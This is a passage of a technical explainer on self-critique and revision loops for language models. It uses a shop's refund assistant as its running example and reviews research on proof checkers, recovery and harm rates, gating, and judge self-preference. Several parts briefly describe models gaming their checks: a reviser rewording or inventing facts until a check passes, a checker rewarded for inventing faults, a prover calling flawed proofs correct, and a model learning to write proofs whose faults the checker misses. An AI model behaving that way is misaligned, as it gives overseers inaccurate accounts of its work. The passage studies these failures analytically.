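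For comparison, Huang and Yang cite MathArena, a project that tests models on newly published competition problems. MathArena generated 32 solutions per problem and selected the best, without using this process. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6 per cent, Grok 4 scored 21.4 per cent and GPT-5 scored 38.1 per cent. Huang and Yang report an accuracy of about 85.7 per cent for all three models with the process.

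The last figure, 85.7 per cent, doesn't match the count of solved problems. Five out of six is 83.3 per cent, and so is 35 marks out of 42, which is what Google DeepMind (2025) reported for its own system after it solved five problems perfectly. A model needs 36 marks to reach 85.7 per cent, so each of the three would have had to earn one mark on Problem 6. They may have done so, since Gemini's attempt correctly found an easy upper bound before its proof went wrong, and a marker might have given a point for that. Huang and Yang neither explain the figure nor break down the marks, so 83.3 per cent is the safer number to quote.

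The percentages are precise, but the grading behind them is less certain. Olympiad coordinators marked Google DeepMind's solutions by the same criteria as the students'. But Huang and Yang name no graders in the main text of their paper, and the documentation for their code, *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* by Yang and Huang (2025), describes the successes as "internal runs". They published all the proofs in full, so any mathematician can check them, but until someone reports having done so, the result of five out of six is the developers' own assessment.

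It is also unclear who carried out the optional review in step 4. If a person struck out the mistaken findings, that person was part of the system. The published code evidently works without a human reviewer, because other groups have run it automatically.

MathArena, one of them, ran the code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code's release. Huang and Yang report that the full process scored 94.5 per cent, enough for third place among 434 human contestants. The model alone scored 57.7 per cent, which would have placed it 92nd. This is better evidence than the olympiad result, because outsiders ran the test and neither the model nor the code could have been fitted to the problems.

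### What the critique contributed

Huang and Yang conclude that the loop of checking and revising was essential to these results. Their comparison can't establish that, because the full process differs from a single answer in at least four ways. It has a prompt emphasising rigour, a second step that adds reasoning tokens, many restarts, and the bug reports. Any of these could have produced part of the gain. To separate their effects, someone would have to remove one at a time and give each version the same computing budget.

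The comparison with 32 attempts rules out the simplest alternative, that making several attempts and selecting well among them would have been enough. Together, the 32 attempts could use about a million reasoning tokens per problem. But each was limited to 32,768 tokens, and according to Huang and Yang, that limit stopped the model from finishing. Simply telling the model to continue from its previous text, without any criticism, might have produced much of the improvement.

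Some problems were also solvable without the loop. For Problem 3, an early version of Huang and Yang's paper cites MathArena's observation that 32 samples give a 50 per cent chance of a rigorous solution. Huang and Yang drew 20 samples. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro solved one of the harder problems when MathArena took the best of four attempts.

Nor did Huang and Yang measure the checker. From long use, they judged that it seldom misses a critical error and would very likely catch a missed one if run a few more times, but they state that they have no quantitative results. An independent test makes that judgement look optimistic, at least for harder problems. Luong, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning*, ran the published code on 60 proof problems, and human experts marked the results out of seven. Converted from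 percentages into marks, the scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro were:

| Problems | Marks available | Model alone | With the process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic set (30) | 210 | 116 | 146 |
| Advanced, from the 2025 US olympiad (6) | 42 | 14 | 22 |
| Advanced, altered from the 2024 international olympiad (6) | 42 | 3 | 8 |
| Advanced, newly written (18) | 126 | 20 | 22 |

The process raised the score in every row, substantially on the basic set but by only two marks out of 126 on the 18 new problems. Luong and colleagues suspect that some systems are overfitted to published competitions. But the model had the same training data when tested without the process, so memorisation can't fully explain the improvement on the older problems. Perhaps the loop helps a model complete a proof it can already partly produce, but does little when the model lacks the central idea.

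The checker also passed many bad proofs on the advanced set. The program made up to 100 parallel runs per problem and stopped once a run returned a solution that the checker had passed five times, which happened for 28 of the 30 problems. The advanced solutions earned 52 marks in total, so at most eight can have scored six or seven, the marks for a correct or nearly correct proof. At least 20 of the 28 accepted proofs therefore had more than minor faults.

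Luong and colleagues work for Google DeepMind, and another of the company's systems ranked first in their table. But the process they were testing also ran on a Google model.

These results are hard to reconcile with *RefGrader*, which tested Gemini 2.5 Pro as a marker of competition proofs and found that the model reliably flagged incorrect solutions and had trouble mainly with partial credit. The number of runs may partly explain the difference. Suppose a single run on a problem has a 3 per cent chance of ending with a bad proof that passes, and never finds a good one. Over 100 independent runs, the chance that at least one bad proof passes is 95 per cent. The proofs in the loop have also been revised several times to satisfy the checker, so their remaining faults may be harder for the checker to detect than those in a first draft. A shop that resubmitted refused requests until the checker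 passed an approval would have the same problem.

Huang and Yang warn users about the price of the calls but give no figures. Their software starts 10 parallel runs by default, and they recommend 10 to 20 for harder problems. Going by the settings, a run that needs no correction takes seven calls (one for the solution, one for the improvement and five for checks) and can use up to about 230,000 reasoning tokens. In the version that Luong and colleagues ran, each run could go through 30 rounds of checking and correcting, although it stopped after 10 failed checks in a row. At two calls per round, 100 runs could in principle take about 6,200 calls and 200 million reasoning tokens for one problem. Most problems would need far fewer, but few shops would pay for even the minimum to decide about a £35 kettle.

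### A critique prompt for refunds

The refund assistant can use the cheap part of this design, which is the wording. The following text could serve as the CHECK instruction in line 5 of the code:

```
You check draft refund decisions. Your only task is to find faults.
Do not correct the draft or write a new decision.

Below are the policy rules, any past cases and notes, the customer's
request, and the draft.

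1. For each reason in the draft, name the rule it relies on. Compare
   every condition of that rule with the facts in the request.
2. Look for rules that apply to the request but that the draft ignores.
3. Only a policy rule can justify a decision. A past case or a note
   cannot.
4. Report each fault in this form:
     Draft:  the exact words at fault
     Rule:   the number of the rule, or "none found"
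     Type:   ERROR if the draft conflicts with a rule or a fact
             GAP if the decision may be right but a fact or a rule
             that it needs is missing
     Reason: one or two sentences
5. After an ERROR, go on to check the parts that do not depend on it.
   After a GAP, assume the missing point is true and check the rest.
6. If there are no faults, reply with exactly these words: no issue
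```

Point 3 deals with the toaster case, which misled the first draft. For the kettle, the model should return a report like this one:

```
Draft:  "The kettle arrived 41 days ago, which is past our 30-day limit."
Rule:   2
Type:   ERROR
Reason: The 30-day limit in rule 1 is for unused items. The customer
        reports a leak and sent a photograph, so the 90-day limit in
        rule 2 applies.
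```

The report identifies the rule, and the REVISE call in line 10 makes the decision. The instruction for that call should let the model keep its earlier decision if it thinks the finding is wrong, provided it cites a rule and a fact in response. Otherwise a false alarm could turn a correct refusal into a refund.

The two types also need different actions, which the eleven-line code doesn't yet handle. A revision can fix an ERROR, because the prompt already contains everything the model needs. It can't fix a GAP caused by a missing photograph, and if the program asks for a revision anyway, the model may invent the fact or reword the draft until the check passes. The program should write to the customer instead. If a rule is missing, the program should search again or pass the request to a member of staff.

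Unlike the olympiad prompt, this one doesn't require a log of the correct steps. A shop that finds its checker passing too many bad drafts could add that requirement, with the verdict on a separate first line for the program to read. The exact words in point 6 matter because line 6 of the code compares the report with "no issue", so "No issues found!" would count as a fault and send a correct draft back for revision.

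## Working out whether a second pass helps or harms

Revision can turn a correct draft into a wrong one, so a critique loop may lower accuracy even while it repairs mistakes. To find out which effect is larger, a shop can save the first draft and the final decision for each request in a batch and have staff mark every draft and decision right or wrong.

### Four outcomes and a break-even point

Suppose staff mark 1,000 requests and find that 900 first drafts were right. Each request then falls into one of four groups, here with invented numbers:

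| First draft | After revision | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 873 |
| Right | Wrong | 27 |
| Wrong | Right | 35 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 65 |

Accuracy rises from 90.0 to 90.8 per cent. The change comes entirely from the two middle rows, where the loop corrected 35 wrong decisions and changed 27 correct ones to wrong, a net gain of eight.

Two rates describe the revision itself. The recovery rate is the share of initially wrong answers that become right, here 35 out of 100, or 35 per cent. The harm rate is the share of initially right answers that become wrong, here 27 out of 900, or 3 per cent. If A is the initial accuracy, R the recovery rate and H the harm rate, revision repairs a fraction (1 − A) × R of all requests and spoils a fraction A × H. Therefore:

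change in accuracy = (1 − A) × R − A × H

For the shop this gives 0.10 × 0.35 − 0.90 × 0.03 = 0.008, the same 0.8 points.

Revision breaks even when H = (1 − A) × R / A, where A is the initial accuracy, R is the share of wrong decisions the loop repairs and H is the share of right decisions it spoils. With 90 per cent initial accuracy and 35 per cent recovery, harm must stay below 3.9 per cent for revision to improve accuracy. A loop that repaired a third of the shop's mistakes would still lower its accuracy if it spoiled one right decision in twenty. The limit tightens as the first drafts improve. With the same recovery rate, it is 8.8 per cent at an initial accuracy of 80 per cent and 1.8 per cent at 95. These limits assume that spoiling a right decision does as much harm as repairing a wrong one does good. If it does twice as much, the limits halve.

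Initial accuracy can matter more than either rate. In *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*, Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) measured both rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with chain-of-verification, in which the model writes and answers questions that test its own draft. On HotpotQA, whose questions require several facts, the recovery rate was 52.1 per cent and the harm rate 6.7. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, they were 31.6 and 8.1. Although both rates were better on HotpotQA, the formula gives a gain of only 0.2 points there, against about 19 on GPQA, because the model already answered 88.3 per cent of the HotpotQA questions correctly and only 32.3 per cent of the GPQA ones. These figures are rough, since each set had only about 100 questions.

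A second pass can help despite a low recovery rate if its harm rate is lower still. *REIN* (2026) reports that a model trained to reflect and abstain corrected 82 of 747 wrong drafts and spoiled only 22 of 2,454 right ones.

### What 29 models did with a second pass

Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, counted the four outcomes for 29 open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download). Each model answered a question, then received the question and its answer again with an instruction to reconsider, but no search results, tools or hints about whether it had been right. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction. The questions came from BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage), GSM8K (school mathematics) and Corr2Cause (whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations).

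| Model and task | Initial accuracy | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Harm rate | Recovery rate | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 44 | 381 | 19.1% | 35.0% | +25.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | 89.3% | 159 | 122 | 5.4% | 35.0% | −1.1 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B, BoolQ | 85.8% | 40 | 96 | 1.4% | 20.7% | +1.7 |

The two Llama models have the same recovery rate, but the second pass helped the smaller one and harmed the larger one. The smaller model started with only 230 right answers, so it lost few by spoiling almost a fifth of them. The larger model started with 2,921 and would have needed a harm rate below 4.2 per cent for a net gain.

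Revising every answer lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task that Zhang reports. Of those 39, 20 were on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions. The largest loss was also on BoolQ, where Devstral-2-123B fell from 91.4 to 30.5 per cent. Guessing would get about half the questions right, so poor reading alone can't explain that score. Either the model systematically changed right answers to wrong ones, or the scoring program couldn't read many of its replies and counted them as wrong.

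The largest gains also call for caution. Llama-3.1-8B solved 81.6 per cent of the GSM8K problems that Tie and colleagues gave it with a plain prompt, but only 17.4 per cent in Zhang's first pass. For Qwen2.5-72B, the figures are 91.1 and 40.9 per cent. Something in Zhang's set-up seems to have made the models do much worse on the first pass than they can. One documented run allowed only 256 tokens per answer, which is short for a worked solution. The second pass may therefore have helped Llama mainly by giving it another chance to do the working.

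Zhang also tested five wordings of the instruction with 11 models on BoolQ, keeping their first answers fixed. Two wordings encouraged the model to keep its answer, two pushed it to switch, and a neutral one told it to double-check and change its answer only if the passage clearly contradicted it. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one by the least, and stronger pushes to switch added more harmful changes than helpful ones. The refund CHECK prompt tells the model that its only task is to find faults, which may also push it to switch, so the shop should count how many correct decisions the check spoils before relying on it.

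The program's rules also affect the result. When OLMo-3-7B revised its GSM8K answers, the program kept the old answer unless it found a clear instruction to change it. The model had 533 right answers both before and after revision, but this doesn't show that it chose to keep every answer, because the program kept 432 of them by default. Line 6 of the refund code defaults to revision instead. If harm is the bigger worry, the program could keep the draft when it finds no readable verdict and pass the request to a member of staff.

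### Choosing which answers to revise

A wrapper can also revise only some drafts. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to decide whether to run a second pass. A gate uses only what is available after the first answer, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its words, the length of the response and whether it contains a readable answer. Blocking a revision also saves the computation it would have used.

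A gate has to beat two simpler policies, keeping every first answer and revising every one:

| Model and task | Keep all | Revise all | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, BoolQ | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, Corr2Cause | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 21.7% | 20.9% | 20.9% |

On BoolQ, revising every answer lost more than eight points, but adding the gate turned that loss into a gain of five. The gate let through 276 repairs and 106 harmful changes. For Llama, the gated answers scored 26 points higher than the first answers, but revising everything accounted for nearly all of that gain and the gate added 0.6, so comparing the gate only with the first answers would overstate its effect. With Qwen3-Coder, using the gate meant losing a gain of almost 28 points.

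A gate is therefore worth building if revision repairs many answers but also spoils many, and something in the first response helps predict which will happen. If nearly all the changes are repairs, the wrapper may as well revise every answer. If revision repairs few answers, the wrapper should keep the first drafts.

These comparisons are weaker evidence than their precise figures suggest, and Zhang calls them exploratory. The surviving records don't show that every gate had fixed settings and was tested on separate questions, so some gates may have scored better partly because they were developed using the same data that was used to score them. Zhang could recheck complete before-and-after records for only two of the GSM8K runs. The study also leaves out commercial frontier models and models with more than 123 billion weights, and it uses three fairly old benchmarks. A gate also needs labelled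 examples for training, and most shops will have far fewer for refunds than the 9,427 that BoolQ supplies.

### Why the answer depends on the task

The negative view of unaided revision goes back to *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023). *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz et al., 2026) summarises that paper as finding that models often failed to improve their reasoning without outside feedback. Some earlier successes had relied on a program that had access to the correct answers, much like the *Self-Refine* test in which an outside source identified the wrong ones. A survey, *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi et al., 2024), argued that impractical set-ups and unfair comparisons had made self-correction look better than it was. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) reports that the survey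 identified reliable error detection as the recurring condition for success.

Later work has narrowed the negative result without overturning it. Stav and colleagues tested five newer models on tasks where they expected revision to help. Their clearest case was SAT, in which the model must set each variable to true or false so that a logical formula is true. Finding such values can be very hard, but checking them only requires substituting them into the formula. Revision raised Mistral Large's accuracy from 34.6 to 65.0 per cent, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 75.6 to 93.6 and Gemini 3 Pro's from 97 to 100. At most 2.1 per cent of all answers went from right to wrong.

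The same models spoiled a much larger share of their right answers on questions that are harder to check. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level test, DeepSeek V3.1 improved from 13.5 to 20.0 per cent, even though it changed 63 per cent of its initially right answers to wrong ones. Its score rose only because so few of its answers were right to begin with. At that harm rate, an assistant that started at 90 per cent would lose more than half its score, even if it corrected every wrong answer.

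Stav and colleagues then had two other models rate how easily answers could be checked in each part of a large reasoning benchmark. Revision tended to improve accuracy more in the parts where answers were easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). In a word game, by contrast, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue in about 99 per cent of turns and its score fell. A revision rate that high is a useful warning because it can be measured before anyone marks the answers.

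Refund decisions fall somewhere between these cases. Comparing 41 days with a 90-day limit is as easy as checking a formula, but deciding from a customer's description whether an item is "unused" may be harder. The CHECK prompt should help most with conditions like the time limit.

A gain from revision may also be no larger than the gain from a fresh attempt. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (Tao, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. On multiple-choice mathematical reasoning questions, revision was no better than generating another answer for four of five models and slightly worse for Claude 3.5. Revision made all five models less accurate at inferring a film reviewer's rating from the review. People given the same two passes improved on both tasks. Part of the damage came from the prompt, which asked the model to agree or disagree with the earlier answer. Neutral wording reduced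 the damage but did not eliminate it.

Tao and colleagues explain these results by arguing that a model can't become more certain of an answer without new outside information. Stated that strongly, the argument conflicts with the SAT results, because the formula contains everything needed to check an answer, and a model may not have done that check on its first pass. The argument is more convincing for a film rating, where a second reading offers no comparable test.

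### Models that already check their own work

Reasoning models, which developers train to write out a long chain of thought before answering, often re-examine their answers without instruction from a wrapper. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined 3,427 responses to mathematics problems from each of eight such models and compared the first answer in each chain with the last. More than 90 per cent of the re-examinations confirmed the existing answer, and usually fewer than 2 per cent corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer took up 16.8 to 47.8 per cent of the tokens and added only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points of accuracy.

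*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) reports similar results for checks that follow an initial answer. DeepSeek-R1 corrected five failed answers, all by changing their format. QwQ, another reasoning model, corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

Both papers study reflection inside a single response. A wrapper that makes a separate call with a strict prompt could do better, but the evidence on separate calls is mixed. Tie and colleagues report only marginal gains for most models of this type, and Gemini 3 Pro gained just 1.4 points on the open-ended part of the reasoning benchmark that Stav and colleagues used. But in Zhang's study, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B gained 6.5 points on GSM8K.

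Some of the larger gains may come from completing unfinished reasoning. When Zhang ran Phi-4-reasoning-plus on GSM8K, a 1,024-token limit cut off 650 of its 1,319 first chains of thought. If other reasoning models in the study were cut off in the same way, their second pass partly gave them more room to reason, as the second step of Huang and Yang's olympiad process did by design. A builder can test for this by raising the limit on the first pass and checking whether the gain from revision shrinks.

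### Repaired formats that look like repaired answers

A scoring program looks for an answer in the model's text, so it marks a response wrong if the response ends before stating one. A second pass may then only state the correct answer the model had already reached, but the results will count this as a corrected mistake.

Chen, Qu and Wang separated this effect from real changes of answer by splitting the change in accuracy into three parts:

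change in accuracy = net gain where both answers are readable + right answers gained where only the revision is readable − right answers lost where only the first answer is readable

They applied it to models with up to 12 billion weights. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, revision appeared to raise Qwen3.5-9B's accuracy by 14.5 points, but only 0.8 of those points came from cases where both answers were readable. Format problems can also create an apparent loss. Revision lowered Qwen3.5-2B's accuracy on GSM8K by 21.3 points with prompts that often left the model without room to finish, but by only 1.7 points with repaired prompts.

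The split alone doesn't prove that the reasoning was unchanged, because a model might fix its format and change its reasoning in the same revision. Chen, Qu and Wang therefore kept the text of both passes and forced the model to add a readable final answer to each, using only option letters or digits. In the six tests where at least 8 per cent of first answers had been unreadable, this closed 55 to 85 per cent of the gap between the apparent gain and the gain from readable answers alone. About five points of Qwen3.5-9B's gain on MMLU remained, so format explains most, but perhaps not all, of that improvement.

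Revision also produced a small but real gain for two of the models on short factual questions. The smallest models, with 0.8 and 2 billion weights, often changed readable answers, usually for the worse. Chen, Qu and Wang also tried two much larger models and found no net gain from revising readable answers in any of five tests. But many of the first answers in those tests were unreadable, so the results are weak evidence about how revision affects frontier models.

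This also complicates the positive results. Stav and colleagues sort answers only into right and wrong, so their figures can't be used to tell how much of a gain came from format. Zhang's counts have the same limitation, and some of Llama-3.1-8B's 381 recoveries could be cases where the first answer was unreadable.

An unreadable decision is still a failure for the shop, but a full critique uses a lot of computation to fix it. In one of Chen, Qu and Wang's tests, adding a short phrase that prompted for the final answer recovered 63.5 per cent of the unreadable mathematics answers, while two rounds of revision recovered 19.2 per cent. The refund prompt could require "approve", "refuse" or "ask" on the first line, and the program could request that line again if it is missing. The shop should also count unreadable drafts separately before it works out a recovery rate.

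### From one decision to a chain of steps

In the refund code, only a draft with a reported fault goes back for revision. Each of the two rates is then a product:

recovery rate = catch rate × fix rate

harm rate = false-alarm rate × breakage rate

The catch rate is the share of wrong drafts that the checker flags, and the fix rate is the share of those flagged drafts that revision corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct drafts that the checker flags, and the breakage rate is the share of those flagged drafts that revision makes wrong.

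Measuring these rates separately helps a builder decide what to improve. When Tao and colleagues told models which of their multiple-choice answers were wrong, GPT-4o fixed 33.4 per cent, about the same as the 33.3 per cent expected from guessing among the three remaining options. DeepSeek-R1 fixed 41.3 per cent and Llama-3.1-405B only 16.8 per cent, so a better checker alone would leave most of these errors in place. False alarms were the main problem in *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science. Across five models, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6 per cent of the changes from right to wrong, the model had criticised something that was correct.

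The effects accumulate when a task has several steps that must all succeed. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, *n* steps succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. Checking and revising each step before the next one begins changes *p* to

*p*′ = *p* × (1 − H) + (1 − *p*) × R

and the whole chain then succeeds with probability (*p*′)ⁿ, a model that Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, uses in a company's study of its own product.

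Without a check, a chain of ten steps that each succeed 95 per cent of the time succeeds in 59.9 per cent of cases. In an illustrative case, the checker catches 20 per cent of errors and revision fixes 75 per cent of those, which gives a recovery rate of 15 per cent. If revision does no harm, each step succeeds 95.75 per cent of the time and the chain 64.8 per cent. If the checker also flags 4 per cent of correct steps and revision breaks a quarter of those, the harm rate is 1 per cent. Each step then succeeds 94.8 per cent of the time and the chain 58.6 per cent, which is worse than having no check.

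The steps in a real task are rarely independent. If the refund assistant misreads the delivery date at the start, every later check may accept the wrong date and pass the steps that follow from it. The harm rate is also hard to measure precisely enough. In this example, it must stay below about 0.8 per cent for the check to do more good than harm. A test in which revision left all of 300 right steps intact would still be compatible with a harm rate of nearly 1 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

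## Choosing what does the checking

The catch rate and the false-alarm rate of a critique loop depend mainly on its checker, which need not be the model that wrote the draft. Builders have five main options:

| Checker | What it can detect | Cost | How it tends to err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same conversation | Faults it can recognise when something prompts it to look | One more call, with the whole conversation as input | Carries on from its own mistake |
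| Same model, fresh conversation | The same faults, without its earlier reasoning in view | One more call | Has the same gaps in knowledge as the writer and favours its own answers |
| Different model | Some faults that the first model can't recognise | One more call, at the other model's price | Misses faults that both models share |
| Model trained to check | Faults like those in its training examples | Expert marking and training | Learns any bad habit that its training rewards |
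| Program | Any breach of a condition that somebody has written as code | Time to write it, then almost nothing | Ignores everything else and trusts its inputs |

### The same model as writer and checker

Chat models receive their input in turns, each labelled as the user's or the model's own. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, tested whether the label affects a model's ability to correct a mistake. Tsui planted the same mistake, such as the answer 3 to the question 1 + 1, either in the user's turn or in the model's own, and let the model continue. The "blind spot" compares the two results:

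blind spot = 1 − (accuracy with the mistake in the model's turn) / (accuracy with the mistake in the user's turn)

A model that recovered from 80 per cent of the mistakes in the user's turn and 28 per cent of those in its own would have a blind spot of 65 per cent. The blind spot averaged 64.5 per cent across 14 open models without reasoning training and was 41.4 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.

Tsui attributes the blind spot to ordinary training examples, which rarely show anyone correcting themselves. Adding "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3 per cent. Nobody had told the models to look for mistakes, so explicitly asking them to check, even in the same conversation, may work much better than the average suggests.

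Line 5 of the refund code avoids this problem by sending the draft as part of a new input, but that removes only a small part of the difficulty. A model that misunderstands "unused" will still misunderstand it in a fresh conversation. Tsui also collected mistakes that models had made themselves and left uncorrected. When Tsui put these in the user's turn, the models caught only 4.3 to 10.8 per cent of them.

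A model may also rate its own work too highly. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judging model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. This is hard to measure, because the model's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), which concerns medical questions, therefore compares how a judge and a panel of outside judges rank the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer higher than the outside judges did, and removing the scoring rubric did not weaken the effect. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced the bias by about 8 per cent, so hiding the author's name is a poor safeguard.

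Using a different model as the checker avoids a model's preference for its own text, but the checker may still favour text from a related model. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) reports self-preference in all the models it tested on images and text, though GPT-4o had little. Among models based on Alibaba's Qwen, judges also favoured another member of the family in nine of 12 pairings. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites similar earlier findings, including one that judges favour models that behave like them. A model from another family is therefore a better choice of checker.

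In all of these experiments, judges scored or ranked answers from several models, whereas a critique loop checks one draft at a time. Self-preference probably also makes a model accept more of its own flawed drafts, but these studies don't measure how many more.

### A model trained to find faults

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a model to check and write mathematical proofs. Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's weights to make outputs that earn a higher reward more likely.

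The checker reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives one of three scores. A complete and rigorous proof scores 1, a proof with sound logic but small errors or omissions scores 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a critical gap scores 0. Experts scored sample proofs on the same scale. If *s* is the expert's score and *s*′ the checker's, the first version of the reward was

reward = *F* × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|)

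where *F* is 1 if the answer has the required format and 0 otherwise. The formula rewards the right score, whatever the reason for it. Suppose an expert gave a proof 0 because its induction step fails. A checker that objected to a perfectly good definition and then gave 0 would earn the full reward, so training could produce a checker that invents faults.

Shao and colleagues closed this loophole with a second checker, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They trained it on a set of the first checker's reports that experts had marked, then made its quality score a third factor in the first checker's reward. The average quality score of the reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the proof scores stayed the same. However, the second checker produced both quality figures, and the first checker had been trained to raise its scores from the second,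 so part of the rise may reflect the second checker's biases.

The model that writes the proofs had a different weakness. When Shao and colleagues prompted it to write a proof and assess it in one response, it tended to claim the proof was correct even when the separate checker easily found flaws. It could still use the checker's reports to improve a proof. They therefore changed its reward to

reward = *F* × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × quality of self-assessment)

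where the checker supplies the proof score, and the second part depends on the accuracy of the self-assigned score and the soundness of the reasons for it. A worthless proof presented as correct earns nothing, while the same proof with an accurate account of its faults earns 0.24. A correct proof that the model also rates as correct earns 1. Admitting a fault pays better than hiding it, but fixing it pays best.

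As the proofs improved, people found it harder to spot their faults. The program therefore collected many reports on each new proof and had the second checker vote on those that claimed a fault. If enough reports with the lowest score were upheld, that score became the proof's label. If no report revealed a genuine fault, the label was 1. This procedure entirely replaced human markers in the last two rounds of training. Shao and colleagues say its labels agreed well with expert judgement but give no figure.

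### A search with 64 proofs and 64 analyses each

For the hardest problems, the finished model wrote 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses in all. The program kept the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and paired each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that reported faults. The model wrote one revised proof for each pair, up to 512 per round. The search ended after 16 rounds, or as soon as one proof passed all 64 of its analyses.

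The same weights wrote and checked the proofs, which suggests that a model can usefully check its own proofs if its training includes checking and it does the check in a separate call.

| Problems | Scored by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| International olympiad 2025 (6) | Experts | 5 solved; 83.3% of the marks |
| China olympiad 2024 (6) | Experts | 4 solved, part of a fifth; 73.8% |
| Putnam 2024, for US and Canadian undergraduates (12) | Experts | 11 solved, small errors in the last; 118 marks out of 120 |
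| The 60 proof problems of Luong and colleagues | Experts | Ahead of Google's Deep Think on the basic half, but not clearly on the advanced half |
| Chinese school league level (91) | Its own checker | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subject areas |
| Olympiad shortlist 2024 (31) | Its own checker | Scores rose as the model made up to eight attempts in sequence |

The best human score in the Putnam contest was 90. Shao and colleagues arranged the expert marking themselves, so it is weaker evidence than marks from the contests' own coordinators, but much stronger evidence than the last two rows. The model had trained to earn high scores from the checker used in those rows, while GPT-5 and Gemini had not, so it could have learned to write proofs whose faults the checker misses.

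Shao and colleagues report that the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 analyses, and that the model usually identified the real faults in the others. Huang and Yang's checker, by contrast, passed many bad proofs on the advanced problems. But Shao and colleagues don't report how often the model accepted bad proofs in the contests.

### Confirming a fault is easier than finding one

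Tyen and colleagues (2024) found that language models often can't locate a mistake in reasoning but can correct it once told where it is. Knowing only that an answer is wrong may not be enough to correct it, as with Tao and colleagues' multiple-choice questions.

Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, applied a similar idea to checking. Deciding whether one reported error is real is a narrower task than searching a whole solution for errors. When gpt-oss-120b checked research-level proofs, its judgements of individual reported errors scored 0.90, compared with 0.68 for its judgements of whole solutions, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

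Their system, OSVerify, gives the two tasks to separate agents, which are model calls with their own instructions. The first splits the solution in two, and usually splits each half again. It looks for errors in the whole and in every part, always with the full solution in view, and reports anything suspicious. The second judges each reported error separately, 16 times, labelling it not real, minor or substantial each time. The program rejects the solution if the share of "substantial" labels for any error reaches a threshold.

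Nie and colleagues set the threshold so that the system rejects few valid solutions, then measured how many invalid ones it rejects. This table gives the share of invalid solutions rejected when the system may reject at most 5 per cent of the valid ones:

| Method (gpt-oss-120b) | Undergraduate contest | Recent contest problems | Research problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-solution check, 16 votes | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
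| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |
| OSVerify, second agent trained | 89.6% | 83.2% | 62.3% |

Adding more votes to the whole-solution check did not help. In a separate run on the undergraduate problems, its result went from 41.4 per cent with 16 votes to 39.7 per cent with 64.

The difference matters most where valid solutions are rare. Let *p* be the share of candidates that are valid, T the share of invalid ones rejected and F the share of valid ones rejected. For each valid solution that gets through, a human reviewer has to read

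1 + (1 − *p*)(1 − T) / (*p*(1 − F))

candidates. If one in ten is valid and F is 5 per cent, the first column's improvement from 38.4 to 70.4 per cent reduces the reading from 6.8 candidates to 3.8.

The thresholds in the table were chosen on the same solutions used for the results, so the table overstates the performance of every method that has a threshold. When Nie and colleagues chose the threshold on 100 other valid solutions, OSVerify still rejected 45 of 58 invalid undergraduate solutions and only two of 50 valid ones. The valid sets are also small. The research set has 35 solutions, so the 5 per cent limit allows only one wrong rejection. Nie and colleagues estimated that a full check of one solution used about 187,000 tokens, although OSVerify also did better than voting at equal token budgets.

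*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, whose author helped build OSVerify, describes a draft proof about the Manin constant in number theory. Twelve rounds of review with models including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors, but OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, found one that affected three places. This is a single case chosen by the developers, who don't report how many false alarms mathematicians had to read in such reviews.

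The shop can borrow the design by adding a second call whenever the CHECK call reports a fault. The second call receives the policy, the request, the draft and that one fault, and judges whether the fault is real and would change the decision. If most drafts pass the first check, the extra call will be rare and add little to the bill. It can reduce false alarms, but it can't catch a fault that the first check missed.

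### Programs and other outside tools

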